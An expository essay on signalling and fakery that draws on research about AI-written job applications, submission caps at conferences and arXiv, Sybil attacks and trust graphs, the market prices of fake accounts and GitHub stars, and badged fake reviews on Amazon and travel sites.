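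The critics are right about the logic, because Spence's inequality sets no minimum on the honest sender's cost, which can be zero. Biologists still argue about which animal signals work this way. The logic is encouraging for anyone designing a review system, because reviews can be credible without burdening honest reviewers. But when honest signals cost the sender little, someone has to catch and punish liars. The wasps do this themselves by fighting, while a shopping site needs moderators, courts or customers who check.

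### Two minutes of effort

Cover letters offer a rare chance to observe a costly signal become easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT was released during this period, in November 2022, and the site released its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

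The researchers measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job post and the submission of the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was 1.47 minutes. To score the letters, they had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, answer nine questions about each one, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood the task. The answers gave a score from 0 to 18, with double weight on questions about tailoring. Letters nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. On a sample of letters, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

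Before ChatGPT, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 cut in price. Employers had good reason to prefer these letters, because a given worker's letters scored higher when the worker spent longer on the application, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Most letters took under two minutes, but they were still a useful signal because careful workers were more willing than careless ones to spend that time.

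The writing tool removed that difference. Letters written with it averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for letters before ChatGPT, and those that took more time tended to score lower. Across all applications in the last months of the data, the value of a letter one standard deviation better fell from about $26 to $15. By then a high score no longer predicted a successful job, though effort, which employers couldn't see, still did.

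### Simulating a market without letters

To estimate the effect of losing only the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a Spence-style model. Each worker has an ability and a minimum acceptable payment, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. For a worker of ability a, effort e costs e²/(2·exp(a)), so one more unit of ability cuts the cost of the same effort by 63%. More effort raises the letter's score, which also depends partly on luck. Employers then choose workers based on price, score and visible record.

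Since ability can't be observed, they inferred it from behaviour. Hiring data from before ChatGPT showed how much extra effort or a lower price improved a worker's chances. They assumed that every worker had chosen the best available combination of effort and price, then solved for the ability and minimum payment that would make that choice the best one. On this reasoning, a worker who spent five minutes where most would spend one must find effort easy and therefore have high ability.

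In a simulation of the same market without letters, employers hired the top fifth of workers by ability 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. The loss of information explains only part of this shift. Abler workers also tended to need higher pay, so they did badly once employers chose mainly on price. The workers' records could not replace the letters, because reputation, country and the other visible characteristics together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

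Total welfare changed little. Workers as a group lost 4%, while employers gained slightly because the fall in the average winning price, from $108 to about $103, more than offset the weaker hires. The losses fell mainly on able workers, especially those who needed higher pay.

These results depend on the assumption that ability makes it easier to put effort into applications. The link between effort and five-star jobs supports this assumption, but some workers may write long letters because they are short of work. The simulation also removes letters completely and holds everything else fixed, while the real market kept changing.

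### How employers adjusted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the months around the tool's release on the same site more closely. They analyzed 5.8 million applications for PHP programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023, and measured how tailored each letter was by its overlap in important words with the job post. Only workers on certain membership plans had access to the tool, so they could compare workers with and without it.

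Access made letters more tailored, with the largest gains for workers who had previously written generic ones. After the release, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The decline began in the first month. Reliance on tailoring fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before the release and by 28.5% among the others.

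Workers who didn't use the tool lost out too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Some of them may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't reliably tell which applicants had written every word themselves. Forgery generally harms honest senders in this way, because readers who can't tell them from forgers must discount both.

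Employers turned to work histories, giving a worker's reputation score 22% more weight when deciding whom to message. A work history is harder to fake than a letter because it requires completed jobs and ratings from the people who paid for them, but even able newcomers don't have one. If Galdin and Silbert are right that visible characteristics reveal little about ability, work histories are also a poor replacement for letters.

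When employers gave letters less weight, they reduced both the benefit of faking one and their own risk of being fooled. An agent that starts each purchase with no memory of earlier ones can't learn to do this from experience, as the employers perhaps did, so its developer has to teach it. If the agent keeps giving credit for polished prose, people will still have a reason to fake it.

### Evidence on the other side

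However, Cui and colleagues found no change in prices or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. This is consistent with the simulation, which predicted only a small drop in hiring but a much larger change in who gets hired. Completion rates measure that larger change only roughly. Also, only 17% of applications used the tool, and the data covered just five months after its release.

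Human effort still seemed to count. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute, but each extra minute of editing was associated with a roughly one-fifth higher chance of an offer. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so this doesn't prove that editing helps. More time spent on AI-written letters was also associated with lower tailoring scores, so perhaps the edits that appealed to employers made letters look less like the job post.

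The clearest evidence in favour of writing help comes from *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, those offered help were 8% more likely to be hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them. Wiles and her colleagues conclude that clear writing helps employers see a worker's ability but is not itself a signal of it.

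The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because the help in that experiment was an older kind that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. Galdin and Silbert found that employers before ChatGPT placed a high value on tailoring to the job and no detectable value on the general qualities in their scoring, such as correct English and a professional tone. Correcting grammar therefore makes an application easier to read without removing the evidence that the applicant cared enough to read the job post, which is lost when AI generates the tailoring. Galdin and Silbert similarly conclude that AI help can improve writing meant to inform, such as an employer's job description, but harms writing meant to persuade.

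### Cheaper writing, higher bills

When a signal becomes easy to imitate, an honest sender could respond by sending a more impressive one. Vaccari (2026) models this response in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* and finds that AI help can leave people worse off even when employers still learn exactly who is able.

In an invented example, a strong applicant and a weak one would each gain 12 from being taken for strong. Without AI, each unit of quality in a letter costs the strong applicant 2 and the weak one 4. The strong applicant can stand out with a letter of quality 3, at a cost of 6, because the weak one would have to spend the entire gain of 12 to match it. An AI tool then lowers the costs to 1 and 1.5 per unit, including the tool's price. The weak applicant can now match the old letter for 4.5, so the strong applicant has to raise the quality to 8 to stand out. That costs 8, a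 third more than before, even though each unit of quality now costs both applicants less.

In this example, the strong applicant's total cost is the gain multiplied by the ratio of the two costs: 12 × 2/4 before the tool and 12 × 1/1.5 after it. Halving both costs would leave this total unchanged. As the two costs move closer together, the total approaches the whole gain, and once they are equal, no letter can distinguish the applicants.

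Vaccari adds a company that sells the tool. The company can profit from improving the tool for weak applicants, because the threat of imitation makes strong applicants buy more. Employers can partly avoid this by asking for evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. But expanding such trials modestly can leave employers knowing less if the company responds by changing its prices and selling to weak applicants instead of strong ones. These results are theoretical, and there is no estimate of how often they occur in practice. They come from a model with two kinds of applicant, which assumes that strong applicants have their greatest cost advantage in the trial.

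### A talk for every paper

Academic institutions have begun to replace signals that AI has made easy to fake. At STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a paper that solved a hard problem used to be good evidence that its authors understood the problem. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write such papers without that understanding. The organisers worry about the number of papers, their quality, and talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

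For the 2027 conference they introduced several rules as an experiment. An author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly so that people will stand behind their work and not submit unfinished drafts. Every paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with slides and editing, but a listed author must be visible and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

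The video comes closest to meeting Spence's condition. An author who understands a proof can record an explanation in an afternoon. Someone who only prompted a model has to learn the proof first or risk embarrassment in a half-hour recording, and has to do this again for each paper. Using AI to learn the material would still produce the understanding the conference wants. A greater weakness is that an author could read from a script written by AI, since reviewers can't interrupt a recording with questions and aren't required to watch it.

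The limit of five instead restricts how many papers a person can submit, without making bad papers harder to submit than good ones. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its public list shows 1,665, roughly double the earlier total even with the limit. We don't know how many people would have submitted without it, and the rules may still have improved the papers, which a count doesn't measure.

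CVPR, a large computer vision conference, limits submissions partly by track record. Its *2027 Author Guidelines* allow each author up to 25 papers, but only one of them can be a paper on which no author has a qualifying publication at an established venue. Like the employers' turn to work histories, this rule is hardest on newcomers.

### arXiv's monthly cap

arXiv, the main site where scientists in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before peer review, had relied on the time it takes to write one. As Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains, there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few people who were far above it. With AI that limit has become uncertain. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter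 to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

The cap may not reduce the total by much. Twenty thousand people who each post two papers a month can supply 40,000 without breaking the rule. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects. STOC's limit prevents this by counting every paper on which a person appears.

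Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours of volunteer moderators, when researchers with AI tools can do sound work much faster than before. That is a fair criticism of any flat limit, because a flat limit stops good and bad prolific researchers at the same point. Avasthi also objects that rejected papers count towards the total, but this is the only part of the rule that penalizes weak papers more than good ones. Someone who submits a paper likely to be rejected risks using half of the month's allowance without getting anything posted.

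All of these caps rely on each person having only one name. That is a reasonable assumption in a research field where people meet at conferences and have careers to protect. On a site that can identify only accounts, a limit of two reviews a month would mainly lead a forger to open more accounts. Whether the limit deters anyone depends on how much money or effort it takes to open another one.

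## Fake identities and what they cost

On most websites anyone can open another account in a few minutes, and a forger can buy accounts in bulk. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have studied whether a system can prevent fake identities without knowing who its users are. It mostly can't, but it can make fake identities more expensive or limit what their owner gains from them.

### Douceur's argument

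John Douceur of Microsoft Research described the problem for peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files for one another, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The name comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities. Someone who keeps a file on three of these computers can lose one copy and still have the file, but the extra copies don't help if all three computers are really one machine.

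Conditions in Douceur's model favor honest participants because every message arrives, nobody can block anyone else, and everyone can use encryption. But participants know one another only by their messages, so two of them can show they are separate only by doing something one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute.

One of his puzzles resembles those that Bitcoin miners solve. The tester sends each applicant a different random number. The applicant tries adding different characters to it until a hash, a function that scrambles its input unpredictably, gives a result ending in a set number of binary zeros. The applicant can find the right characters only by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected effort. The tester can check an answer in one step.

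The puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest participant with the least computing power to solve in the time allowed. An attacker with 1,000 times that power can therefore solve 1,000 puzzles in the same time and enter under 1,000 names.

Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can solve one puzzle to get an identity, then use the same computer to get another. If a puzzle takes ten minutes, one computer can create 144 identities a day. A storage test can avoid this problem because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the data each participant agreed to hold. But the test works only if it fills most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for anything useful.

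Members could instead admit anyone whom three existing members vouch for. But an attacker who passes the puzzle test under three identities can then use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the weakest computer can exploit vouching if honest members run their tests at different times. It can take the test under a different name for each group of three members, so 3,000 honest members would vouch for 1,000 of its names, with three members vouching for each.

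Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority, a network can keep out fakes only under three conditions: participants have nearly equal resources, everyone is tested at once by everyone else, and each identity must be vouched for by more participants than there are bad ones. He judged, but did not prove, that these conditions are unrealistic in a large system. His judgement has held up, since some users now have a cheap phone and others rent data centres.

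The argument shows that fakes can get in, but it gives much less information about what they cost. An attacker who has to solve 1,000 puzzles at once still needs 1,000 times the equipment needed for one, which may cost more than the fakes are worth.

### Authorities and scarce resources

The obvious defense against fake identities is to have an authority, such as a government or a bank, check each applicant and certify one identity per person. Credentials that limit each person to one account are a modern version. The system is only as reliable as the authority, which users have to trust with their personal details.

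Some systems depend on an authority that their designers gave little thought to. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. He warned that the planned move to IPv6 would undermine this. Today a single home connection often comes with 2^64 IPv6 addresses, so a rule of one vote per address no longer limits anyone with such a connection.

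The other common response is to test for a scarce resource. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers and about eleven approaches, found that researchers proposed such tests most often, and that no approach worked in general. Bitcoin avoids counting identities. A miner's chance of adding the next block of transactions depends on its computing power, so it gains nothing by splitting into a thousand names. That suits a payment ledger, but few shoppers want reviews weighted by the reviewer's computing power. A website can instead ask for a deposit or, as most platforms do, a phone number.

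### Trust graphs

A forger can create a million accounts and link them to one another for nothing. A link to an honest person is harder to get because that person has to agree to it. So in a network of friendships, a large group of fakes might connect to everyone else through only a few links.

SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006, looks for this narrow connection. Each account traces a long path through the network, and each person along the way directs paths onward by a rule that is chosen at random and then kept fixed. An honest user accepts a stranger if their paths cross. Two honest users' paths usually cross because they run through the same well-connected region. A fake account's path has to enter that region over one of the forger's few links, and all paths that enter over the same link follow the same route from there. The number of fakes accepted therefore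 depends on the number of links, however many accounts the forger creates.

SybilGuard's successors let through fewer fake votes. In a network of a million users, SybilLimit still allowed 10 to 30 per link, and a later vote-counting scheme reduced this to about one.

All of these schemes work only if links to honest people are scarce. On many social networks they are not, because people accept requests from strangers, and a forger with a language model can befriend thousands at once. If 10,000 people accept, even the strictest scheme lets in about 10,000 fake votes. The schemes can also reject honest people who have few links to the rest of the network, such as newcomers or speakers of a minority language. Ten fake votes per link would be a good result in a national poll, but enough to decide the rating of a shoe with five genuine reviews.

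Some designers now accept that fake identities will get in. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a reputation system that aims to be "Sybil tolerant", meaning that it limits how much fakes can gain instead of trying to exclude them.

### If a bad name costs nothing to drop

A forger can also use new identities one after another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder in an online support group. When the members found out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group banished her, she moved on to another.

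In their model, strangers meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so everyone does best by cooperating. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer.

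Established players can deter this by treating newcomers badly. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, and an established player cheats a newcomer with probability q, while newcomers have to cooperate regardless. In a large population, a newcomer then earns 1.9q less in a round than an established player does. Someone who cheats and changes names gains 1 now but, with a 90% chance of still being in the game, loses 1.9q in the next round. Cheating therefore stops paying when

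0.9 × 1.9q ≥ 1

which requires q to be about 58%. At that rate, an honest newcomer's first round is worth about −0.05, compared with 1 if names were permanent. The community as a whole loses about 5% of the benefit of cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than putting newcomers at a disadvantage. Everyone could spare newcomers by agreeing to stop cooperating for good once anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for the whole community.

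Online traders were already wary of newcomers in the 1990s. eBay sellers waited for new buyers' cheques to clear before posting the goods, and people trading Magic cards expected anyone without a reputation to send theirs first. An agent that avoids sellers with no history is applying the same caution, which is sensible but means that honest new shops lose sales.

An entry fee is a more explicit form of dues, but it can keep poor players out when others are much richer. Suppose rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones. To deter a rich cheat in the example above, the fee has to exceed 100. A poor player can expect to gain only 10 from an average stay of ten rounds, so they won't join. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single permanent pseudonym per community that doesn't reveal who they are.

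### Trust measured from the agent's own position

Reputation systems often combine everyone's endorsements into one public score. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of these systems, those that use symmetric functions, can't resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a symmetric function gives the same results if the participants swap labels, so only the pattern of endorsements matters and nobody has a special position. The standard form of PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric.

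An attacker could copy the entire network, creating a fake for every participant and a fake endorsement for every real one. The copy of the most trusted participant would have the same pattern of endorsements as the original, so a symmetric function would have to give both the same score, and the attacker would own an identity tied for first place. The lecture notes *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) include a stronger theorem that no symmetric function can guarantee that an attacker won't improve its rank, even if the attacker can add only one fake.

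Functions that start from a particular participant can do better. For example, a network might contain an agent, a review site it has used before, a good shop and a bad shop. The agent trusts the review site up to 6 points, and the site trusts the good shop up to 5 and the bad shop up to 2. These limits work like the widths of pipes, and a shop's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the agent. The good shop therefore scores 5 and the bad shop 2.

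The bad shop now creates 1,000 fake customers, each of whom trusts it with 100 points. If the agent added up the trust each shop receives, the bad shop would lead 100,002 to 5. Measured as flow from the agent, its score is still 2, because no trust flows from the agent to the fake customers. If the bad shop fooled the review site completely, its score could rise to at most 6, because the agent trusts the site with only 6 points.

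If an agent counts votes by scoring each reviewer separately, the bad shop could endorse 1,000 fake reviewers and each would score 2. The agent has to make all the votes share the limited capacity of the same links, so that the 1,000 reviewers together score 2. The later vote-counting scheme for trust graphs uses this method.

An attacker can't raise its own score in this system, but it can sometimes lower a rival's. Suppose the agent also trusts the good shop directly, with 3 points, so the shop scores 8 and the review site scores 6. The site can outrank the shop by moving its endorsement to a fake account that receives no trust, which lowers the shop's score to 3. PathRank, a method Loiseau describes, prevents both manipulations. It ranks participants by their shortest path from the agent, and the shortest path to a higher-ranked participant never runs through a lower-ranked one.

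In 2011 Sven Seuken and David Parkes argued that reputation systems with three particular properties can't prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later proved that this doesn't hold under a stricter definition of profit, and proposed requirements for a resistant system.

In practice, an agent needs a starting point, because with no history it trusts nobody and scores every shop zero. Its developer can supply a list of trusted reviewers, but the developer then becomes an authority, and any mistakes in the list affect all of the agent's users. Because the scores are personal, a shopping site also can't show everyone the same one, although an agent could calculate its own.

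### The price of a verified account

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index keeps a daily record of what vendors charge to get a new account past the phone check on more than 500 platforms. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic, and chose large ones with public data on prices and stock. They weight each average price by the number of verifications on sale.

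The University of Cambridge reports that a fake account costs a worldwide average of $0.08 on Meta and Shopify, $0.10 on X and Instagram, $0.11 on TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp. Prices also vary by country, averaging $0.08 across platforms in Russia, $0.26 in the US and $3.24 in Australia. A forger can usually choose the cheapest country, because a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American products without most readers noticing. But WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show their phone numbers, so a forger who wants to look local has to pay the local price. The Jerusalem Post puts the price of a US number at about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, suggests that WhatsApp may also vet accounts more strictly.

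The listed price of a verification understates the cost of a working account when some attempts fail. When researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts worked with one large provider, compared with over 90% with another. At the same listed price, a working account from the first would cost more than four times as much. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms have learned to block cheap virtual numbers, but they can hardly tell a forger's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. However, a forger can spread the cost of one SIM card by using it on hundreds of platforms.

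Demand also affects prices. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Laws may affect prices too. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to outlaw SIM farms, the racks of SIM cards used in this trade.

### Stars for sale

Stars for open-source software on GitHub are also for sale. In July 2024, sellers on the open web charged between $0.10 and $2.00 per star and promised delivery within days or hours. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a malware repository with 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake. At the lowest price, those 109 stars would have cost about $11.

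To find such stars, they searched five and a half years of public GitHub records for two patterns. In one, an account stars a single repository and then does almost nothing else. In the other, groups of at least 50 accounts star the same ten or more repositories within short periods, as they would if a seller were using them to fill orders. The search found 6 million suspected fake stars. The researchers then looked for repositories where these stars spiked suddenly and sharply, and found 18,617. Those repositories had received 3.8 million of the suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts, an average of about 13 per account.

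No one can confirm from public records that a given star is fake, but the method passed two reasonable checks. It found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had exposed. GitHub or the owners had also deleted 90% of the flagged repositories by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories. The search would have missed purchases of fewer than 50 stars, and the owners of some flagged projects may have done nothing wrong.

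Fake stars made up no more than about 1% of all stars in any month, but in July 2024, one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign. A coding agent therefore has much more reason to distrust a new project's 150 stars than a famous project's 50,000, most of which are probably real.

Buyers of fake stars seem to get little lasting benefit. A 1% rise in a project's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in its real ones the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and after two months the association turned negative. He and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect. The later decline matters little to a thief who needs only a few downloads this week, and most of the flagged repositories were active for less than ten days.

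Reading the project's description is not a reliable defence either. When the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini classify repositories from their descriptions, it sometimes missed phishing projects that sounded legitimate. One repository with 197 suspected fake stars appeared to be a machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. Whether other software depends on a project is a better sign. Of the packages linked to flagged repositories, 70% had no other package depending on them. The fake accounts also seldom reported bugs or proposed code changes, which take more work to fake than a star. But if agents start to rely on those signs, sellers will have a reason to fake them too.

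### What a count is worth

A high count is evidence of quality only to the extent that faking it would have been too expensive. The table lists the price of one more unit and of a thousand, assuming no bulk discount. Prices for social-media activity are from 2022, and the rest are from 2024 or 2025.

| Unit | One | One thousand |
|---|---|---|
| View of a social-media post | €0.0001 | €0.11 |
| Like | €0.001 | €1 |
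| Comment | €0.05 | €50 |
| Phone verification for Amazon | $0.12 | $120 |
| Phone verification for WhatsApp | $1.02 | $1,020 |
| GitHub star | $0.10 to $2.00 | $100 to $2,000 |

If fake stars cost 10 cents each, a thousand stars rule out only forgers who expect to gain less than $100. Ruling out those who expect less than $5,000 would take 50,000 stars at that price, or a thousand at $5 each. Someone stealing cryptocurrency stands to gain much more than a student padding a CV, so an agent should demand evidence that costs more to fake before it runs a package than before it reads a page.

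When extra accounts are free to create, a larger count is almost no evidence of more people. On Moltbook, where about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million agents, an owner who added another hundred would have made the site look busier without adding a person. Dividing a count by the average number of agents per owner doesn't show how many people independently support a particular post, because one owner may have run thousands of agents and another only one. Unless an agent reading the site knows which accounts share an owner, it should treat a thousand approving replies as possibly the work of one person.

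A shopping site can raise the price of a fake review well above 12 cents by accepting reviews only from accounts that have bought the product. A thousand fake reviews of an $80 pair of shoes would then cost $80,000, unless the forger can get the money back.

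## Verified-purchase badges and the market for fake reviews

The forger would get much of that $80,000 back, because the forger is usually the seller. When a shoe company pays someone to buy its own shoes, the money returns to the company through the shop, less tax and fees. A faked badge costs whatever the seller loses in the process, which can be only a few dollars for cheap goods.

### What the badge records

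Amazon introduced its "Verified Purchase" label in 2009. The company checks only the purchase and its price, so the badge shows that an account bought the product, not that the review is honest. The buyer may never have opened the box, and someone else may have paid for it.

A purchase can still be useful evidence. Someone who spends $400 on a tablet has passed over every other tablet at that price, which shows a preference better than a paragraph of praise does. He, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Revealed Preference in Online Reviews*, using 147 tablets sold on Amazon in 2012, when about 60% of the reviews had the badge. The share of badged reviews among a tablet's latest 50 predicted its later sales better than its average rating did. But sales measure popularity, not quality, and a tablet that sells well on Amazon will collect more badged reviews anyway.

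### How a false review gets a badge

The best-documented way for sellers to get fake reviews with a verified-purchase badge is to refund the reviewer's purchase. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) followed private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in *The Market for Fake Reviews*. On an average day in mid-2020, they found about 23 such groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new review requests, though the same people often appeared in several groups. When Facebook deleted groups, others soon replaced them.

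A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and then gets the price back through PayPal, usually with the tax and PayPal's fee. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers wanted Americans with a history of reviews and encouraged long write-ups with photos. Unlike a 12-cent account, such a reviewer is a real person who did buy the product, so the verified-purchase badge is technically correct.

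In another method, known as brushing, a seller orders its own product through accounts it controls and sends parcels to strangers, so that the orders have ordinary delivery records. The accounts can then post reviews with a verified-purchase badge. The seller can save money by sending something much cheaper than the product, but a platform that notices one of the accounts may be able to trace the others.

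### The seller's bill

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio work through the refund method for a $25 product that costs $15 to make. The seller sends the reviewer $27.37, which covers the price, $1.64 in sales tax and a $0.73 PayPal fee. Amazon pays the seller $23 for the sale, after an 8% commission. The seller has also given away a product that cost $15, so the review costs

$27.37 − $23 + $15 = $19.37

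The general formula is

cost of a badged review = production cost + price × (tax rate + PayPal fee + Amazon commission) + payment to the reviewer

with a tax rate of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and an Amazon commission of 8% or 15% for most products.

An ordinary sale of this product earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the fake review if it brings in 2.4 more customers. Suppose a competitor's better version costs $20 to make and also sells for $25. A fake review would cost the competitor $24.37, and each sale earns it only $3, so it would need 8.1 more customers.

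This is the reverse of Spence's condition, under which a signal must cost bad senders more than good ones. A company that skimps on materials pays less for each fake review and earns more from each customer it attracts. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio estimate that sellers of cheap imports with large markups often need only about one extra sale per fake review to break even.

A badged fake one-star review of a rival's product costs more than a badged fake five-star review of one's own, because the attacker pays the rival the full retail price. The attacker also shares any benefit with the rival's other competitors. An agent can therefore give a badged one-star review somewhat more weight than a badged five-star one. However, an attacker may be able to return the product, and honest customers sometimes give one star for a late delivery.

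### What the reviews did for sales

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked posts from the Facebook groups and identified about 1,500 products from them. The researchers then tracked each product's ratings, reviews and sales rank on Amazon. Most of the products looked respectable before the first post. The median product cost $24 and had 4.5 stars from 45 reviews, and only 94 were in their first month on the site.

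Once recruiting began, new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The gain in ratings faded within two to four weeks, but the products kept most of their gain in search ranking for at least two months after the campaigns ended.

Many sellers had cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so these figures alone don't show that the reviews raised sales. For better evidence, the researchers used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted reviews much faster than usual. Seventy-four products had started recruiting reviewers just before or during the purge and gained almost no reviews by doing so. Their sales rank worsened by 22%, while the rank of products that recruited at other times improved by 16%.

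Prices, coupons and advertising changed about equally in the two groups. When the researchers pretended the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared. The unlucky group was small. Its products were also older and had more reviews, which the researchers tried to correct for by matching similar products. The reviews almost certainly raised sales, but by how much is less certain.

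Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. The badge would have been little help in choosing which reviews to delete, since 98% of the deleted reviews had one, compared with 96% of those that remained. If we treat the deleted reviews as fake and the rest as genuine, the badge has a likelihood ratio of 96/98, or about 0.98, so it is almost no evidence of whether a review of one of these products is genuine. This figure is rough, since some of the remaining reviews were surely fake too.

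### Do good products buy reviews too?

Fake reviews might do little harm if sellers of good products bought most of them. Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in a 2006 model that this can happen when sellers of the best products gain the most from a higher rating, much as in Nelson's theory of advertising. The seller of a good new product with no reviews also has an understandable motive to buy a few.

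After the fake-review campaigns ended, the products' average ratings fell below their starting level, and the share of one-star reviews rose. The rise was sharpest for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when sellers began recruiting reviewers. Two months after the sellers stopped buying reviews, more than 20% of these products' new ratings were one-star.

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated quality directly for the same set of products, defining it as the chance that a genuine reviewer has a five-star experience. The average was 0.41 for products that bought reviews and 0.64 for products that didn't. From the overlap in reviewers between products, they also estimated that 47% of the average review-buyer's reviews were fake. With those averages, the share of positive reviews on a review-buyer's page would be

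0.47 + 0.53 × 0.41 = 0.69

A product that satisfies 41% of its customers would therefore look slightly better than an honest one that satisfies 64%.

In a survey experiment, shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were poor at telling which products had them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, reading the reviews didn't improve their guesses. The number of reviews was one of the better clues, but shoppers paid little attention to it. The median product with purchased reviews had 77 reviews, compared with 274 for its close competitors. An agent can easily treat a low review count as a warning sign, though this is somewhat unfair to honest new products.

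Agents shouldn't assume that the platform has done all the filtering it could. In Gandhi and colleagues' model, Amazon would lose a little revenue if it eliminated both fake reviews and the mistrust they cause. This result concerns Amazon's incentives and isn't evidence of its intentions. Osborne (2026) reports in *Five Stars Only* that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but the Bureau has made no finding.

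### Expedia and TripAdvisor

A purchase requirement can still reduce manipulation, and the best evidence comes from hotel reviews. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared two travel sites with different rules. TripAdvisor let anyone review a hotel, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months.

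The two sites may attract different travellers, so a difference in ratings alone would be weak evidence of fake reviews. The researchers therefore looked at whether the gap was larger for hotels with more to gain from cheating. An independent hotel with a small owner gets the full benefit of a fake review, whereas a chain caught cheating at one hotel could damage its reputation at all of them.

As expected, an independent hotel with a small owner had an estimated seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel in the sample had 37 five-star reviews there. Hotels next door to a small owner's independent hotel also had about six more fake negative reviews than isolated hotels, compared with an average of 30 one- and two-star reviews per hotel.

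These estimates assume that TripAdvisor's users don't like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. The negative reviews make that explanation less likely, since a taste for independent hotels wouldn't give travellers a reason to dislike the hotel next door. The comparison shows that Expedia had fewer fakes where the motive was strongest, not that it had none. It also can't separate the effect of a room's price from the effect of the risk of being caught, because an Expedia booking both cost money and left a credit card record.

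### A shopping experiment with known quality

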